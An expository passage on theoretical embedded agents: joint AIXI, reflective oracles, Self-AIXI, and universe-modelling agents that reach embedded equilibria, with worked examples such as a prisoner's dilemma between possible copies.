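### Predicting actions along with observations

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to have it predict its actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole history of actions, observations and rewards as one sequence. The agent's actions then become evidence, because programs that predicted them well gain weight and their predictions about rewards count for more.

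Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. If this environment starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture never gives the full series of rewards a probability below 1/1,000. But for some sequence of actions, the corresponding probability in joint AIXI's model shrinks to zero, and the agent never becomes permanently confident that its reward will match its action.

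Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 solves the problem. The predictor then learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Since the rescaled probability of the correct reward approaches 1, the original predictor failed because it assigned some probability to the sequence stopping, not because it predicted the wrong reward. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI keeps returning to the belief that the current step may be its last, even after millions of steps on which the reward matched its action.

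The known failure depends on an incomputable sequence of actions designed to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, or whether rescaling helps in environments that involve chance.

### Reflective oracles

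In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, which AIQI also relies on. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program prints a 1 with probability greater than p, even if the given program queries the same oracle.

Such queries could lead to a paradox. A program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. Either a definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by returning yes or no at random with equal probability, so the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is consistent because the oracle may give either answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query.

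Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI that considers the environments that programs with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. The agent is itself such a program, so these environments include worlds with other reflective AIXIs. When it meets them, its prior therefore has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment positive probability. In repeated games where players see each other's moves and know their own rewards, Bayesian agents with a grain of truth eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone.

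No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that one is limit computable for programs with any finite set of outputs. The proof uses a search that keeps adding questions and refining its earlier answers. If an answer from the tenth stage is never discarded, it changes by less than 1/1,024 in total over all later stages. Wyeth and Hutter see this as a route to practical approximations, and they consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They see its assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

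The reference machine matters as much as before, because one can build a dogmatic prior over the new class in the same way. The oracle also adds an arbitrary choice. If a program may run forever without printing anything, the oracle can divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any proportion.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies it might be following and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as this mixture predicts.

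Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but it can learn to expect its own improvements. Once it predicts that it will plan one step ahead next time, planning one step now amounts to planning two, and so on. Under certain conditions, it comes to act like AIXI. The original paper did not show that the agent's own policy belongs to the mixture. Two later papers, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, used reflective oracles to close this gap.

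A bad reference machine can give an agent that is part of its world false beliefs about itself. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step if it doesn't press a button. Pressing the button opens a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other 0. The agent knows which is which, but its prior assigns a 90% probability to its pulling the wrong one. It therefore expects only 0.1 per step from pressing the button, so it never presses it and never finds out that it would have pulled the right lever. AIXI would press the button, because it assumes that it will choose the better lever.

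Meulemans and colleagues prove that such failures can happen with a Solomonoff prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a reference machine and a computable environment in which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own model of the environment, even though that model has a grain of truth. This refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes violate one of their conditions. Planning further ahead as time passes avoids the problem but doesn't remove dogmatic beliefs about the environment.

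### Agents that model whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about the environment, which Self-AIXI keeps separate. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent's model ρ is a weighted average of universes, and the probability ρ assigns to the next action serves as the agent's model of itself. To evaluate an action, the agent updates ρ as if it had observed itself taking that action, then predicts the response. A policy with the highest value by this method is called an embedded best response.

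The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference this makes. Two players each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, but two players who always act alike do better by cooperating.

Suppose each agent cares only about the current round and gives a prior weight α to the hypothesis that the other is an identical copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. After k rounds in which both defect, the probability of a copy is

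α / (α + (1 − α)·m_k)

where m_k is the prior probability that a policy drawn at random defects in all k rounds. The agent cooperates once the result exceeds 1/2. If α is 0.1 and m_k halves with each of the first few rounds, the probability reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Two such agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from then on.

The choice of reference machine can determine whether the agents cooperate. Suppose m_k never falls below 0.01, because some policies defect forever. With α = 0.5, the agents cooperate from the second round. A machine that makes the copy hypothesis seven bits longer reduces α to about 0.004, so the probability of that hypothesis never exceeds 28% and the agents defect forever.

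Meulemans and colleagues expect α to be large, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. They note that agents that do not model themselves could also cooperate if they gave enough weight to an environment that copies their moves. They consider that weight harder to justify, because the opponent in fact chooses separately. But a program that copies a move is also very short, so a preference for short programs does not clearly favour either explanation.

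### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

Meulemans and colleagues construct two classes that contain every computable universe and also universes with agents of this kind. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the mixture's own predictions.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
| --- | --- | --- |
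| Programs that never finish | Their missing probability goes to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Their missing probability is left out |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Can cover an endless future | Covers a finite number of steps, which can grow |

In repeated games with visible moves and known rewards, agents with a grain of truth converge to what the paper calls an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are within ε of the true probabilities of future events. If all the agents use the same mixture, their behaviour also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium, in which agents evaluate deviations using a common account of how their choices are related instead of their private beliefs.

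In general environments, agents may see different things and have to learn their rewards. The theorems then guarantee only a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. This guarantee is weak, because Meulemans and colleagues also prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The policy "always pull left" therefore qualifies under some beliefs, just as it counted as Pareto optimal.

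On every reference machine, a Solomonoff prior over universes treats some policies and environments as related, and there is no limit to how strong the relation can be. If a policy and an environment each take 100 bits to describe but only 110 bits together, the pair is roughly 2⁹⁰ times as probable as it would be if the two were independent. But the machine still determines which pairs have short joint descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that they have replaced an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

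Meulemans and colleagues also warn that modelling whole universes may make bad priors worse. Suppose that in nearly every universe where the agent pulls the right arm, the slot machine happens to break at that moment, though the pull doesn't cause it. The agent would still take pulling right as evidence of a breakdown, so it would keep pulling left and never test the belief. They cite Thompson sampling as a possible remedy but leave safe exploration as an open problem.

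### When a failure counts in favour of the standard

Defenders of AIXI reply that most embeddedness objections are informal, and that proving exactly where AIXI fails is a way of using it as a standard. The copying environment supports this reply, because the theorem specifies a model, a failure and a repair that works in deterministic environments, whereas the complaint that "AIXI ignores the fact that it is part of the world" is vague. Defenders add that people acted effectively for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from matter.

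This is a good defence of AIXI as a reference point for research, but a weaker defence of AIXI as an upper limit. The Legg-Hutter average leaves out worlds that contain other AIXIs and worlds that can corrupt the agent's planning, so AIXI's top score is no evidence of how well it would do in those worlds.

The replacements have their own limits. Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as a potential gold standard for learning among many agents. But these agents are incomputable too, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle. Any computable version would probably lack the grain of truth that the convergence theorems require.
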